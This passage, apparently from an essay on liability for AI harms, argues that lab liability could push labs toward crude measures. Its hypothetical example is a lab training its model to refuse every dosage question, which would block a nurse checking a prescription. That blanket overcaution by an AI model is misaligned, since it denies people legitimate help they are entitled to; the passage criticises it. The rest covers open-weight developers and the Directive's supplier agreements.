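A lab's ways of preventing harm are also cruder than a deployer's. The maker of the parenting app can ask for a child's age and weight before it answers. A lab that supplies thousands of products may find it cheaper to train the model to refuse every question about doses. That would protect the child with the fever, but it would also stop a nurse from checking a prescription in a hospital's software. The lab could also refuse to sell to medical companies, as Fischer feared suppliers of implant materials would. Either response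 could harm patients without appearing in accident figures.

Developers of open-weight models would have the most trouble paying damages, because they collect no fee for each use that they could raise to cover them. If they had to pay for the harm caused by every product built on their models, many would probably stop publishing them. Deployers would then have fewer models to choose from and would depend more on the largest labs.

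Exempting small developers would keep them in business, but they are also the least able to pay for the harm they do. The Directive partly solves this by letting a company that builds a small supplier's software into its product agree in advance not to recover damages from that supplier. The victim can still sue either company, so the agreement protects the supplier only if the other company can afford to pay.
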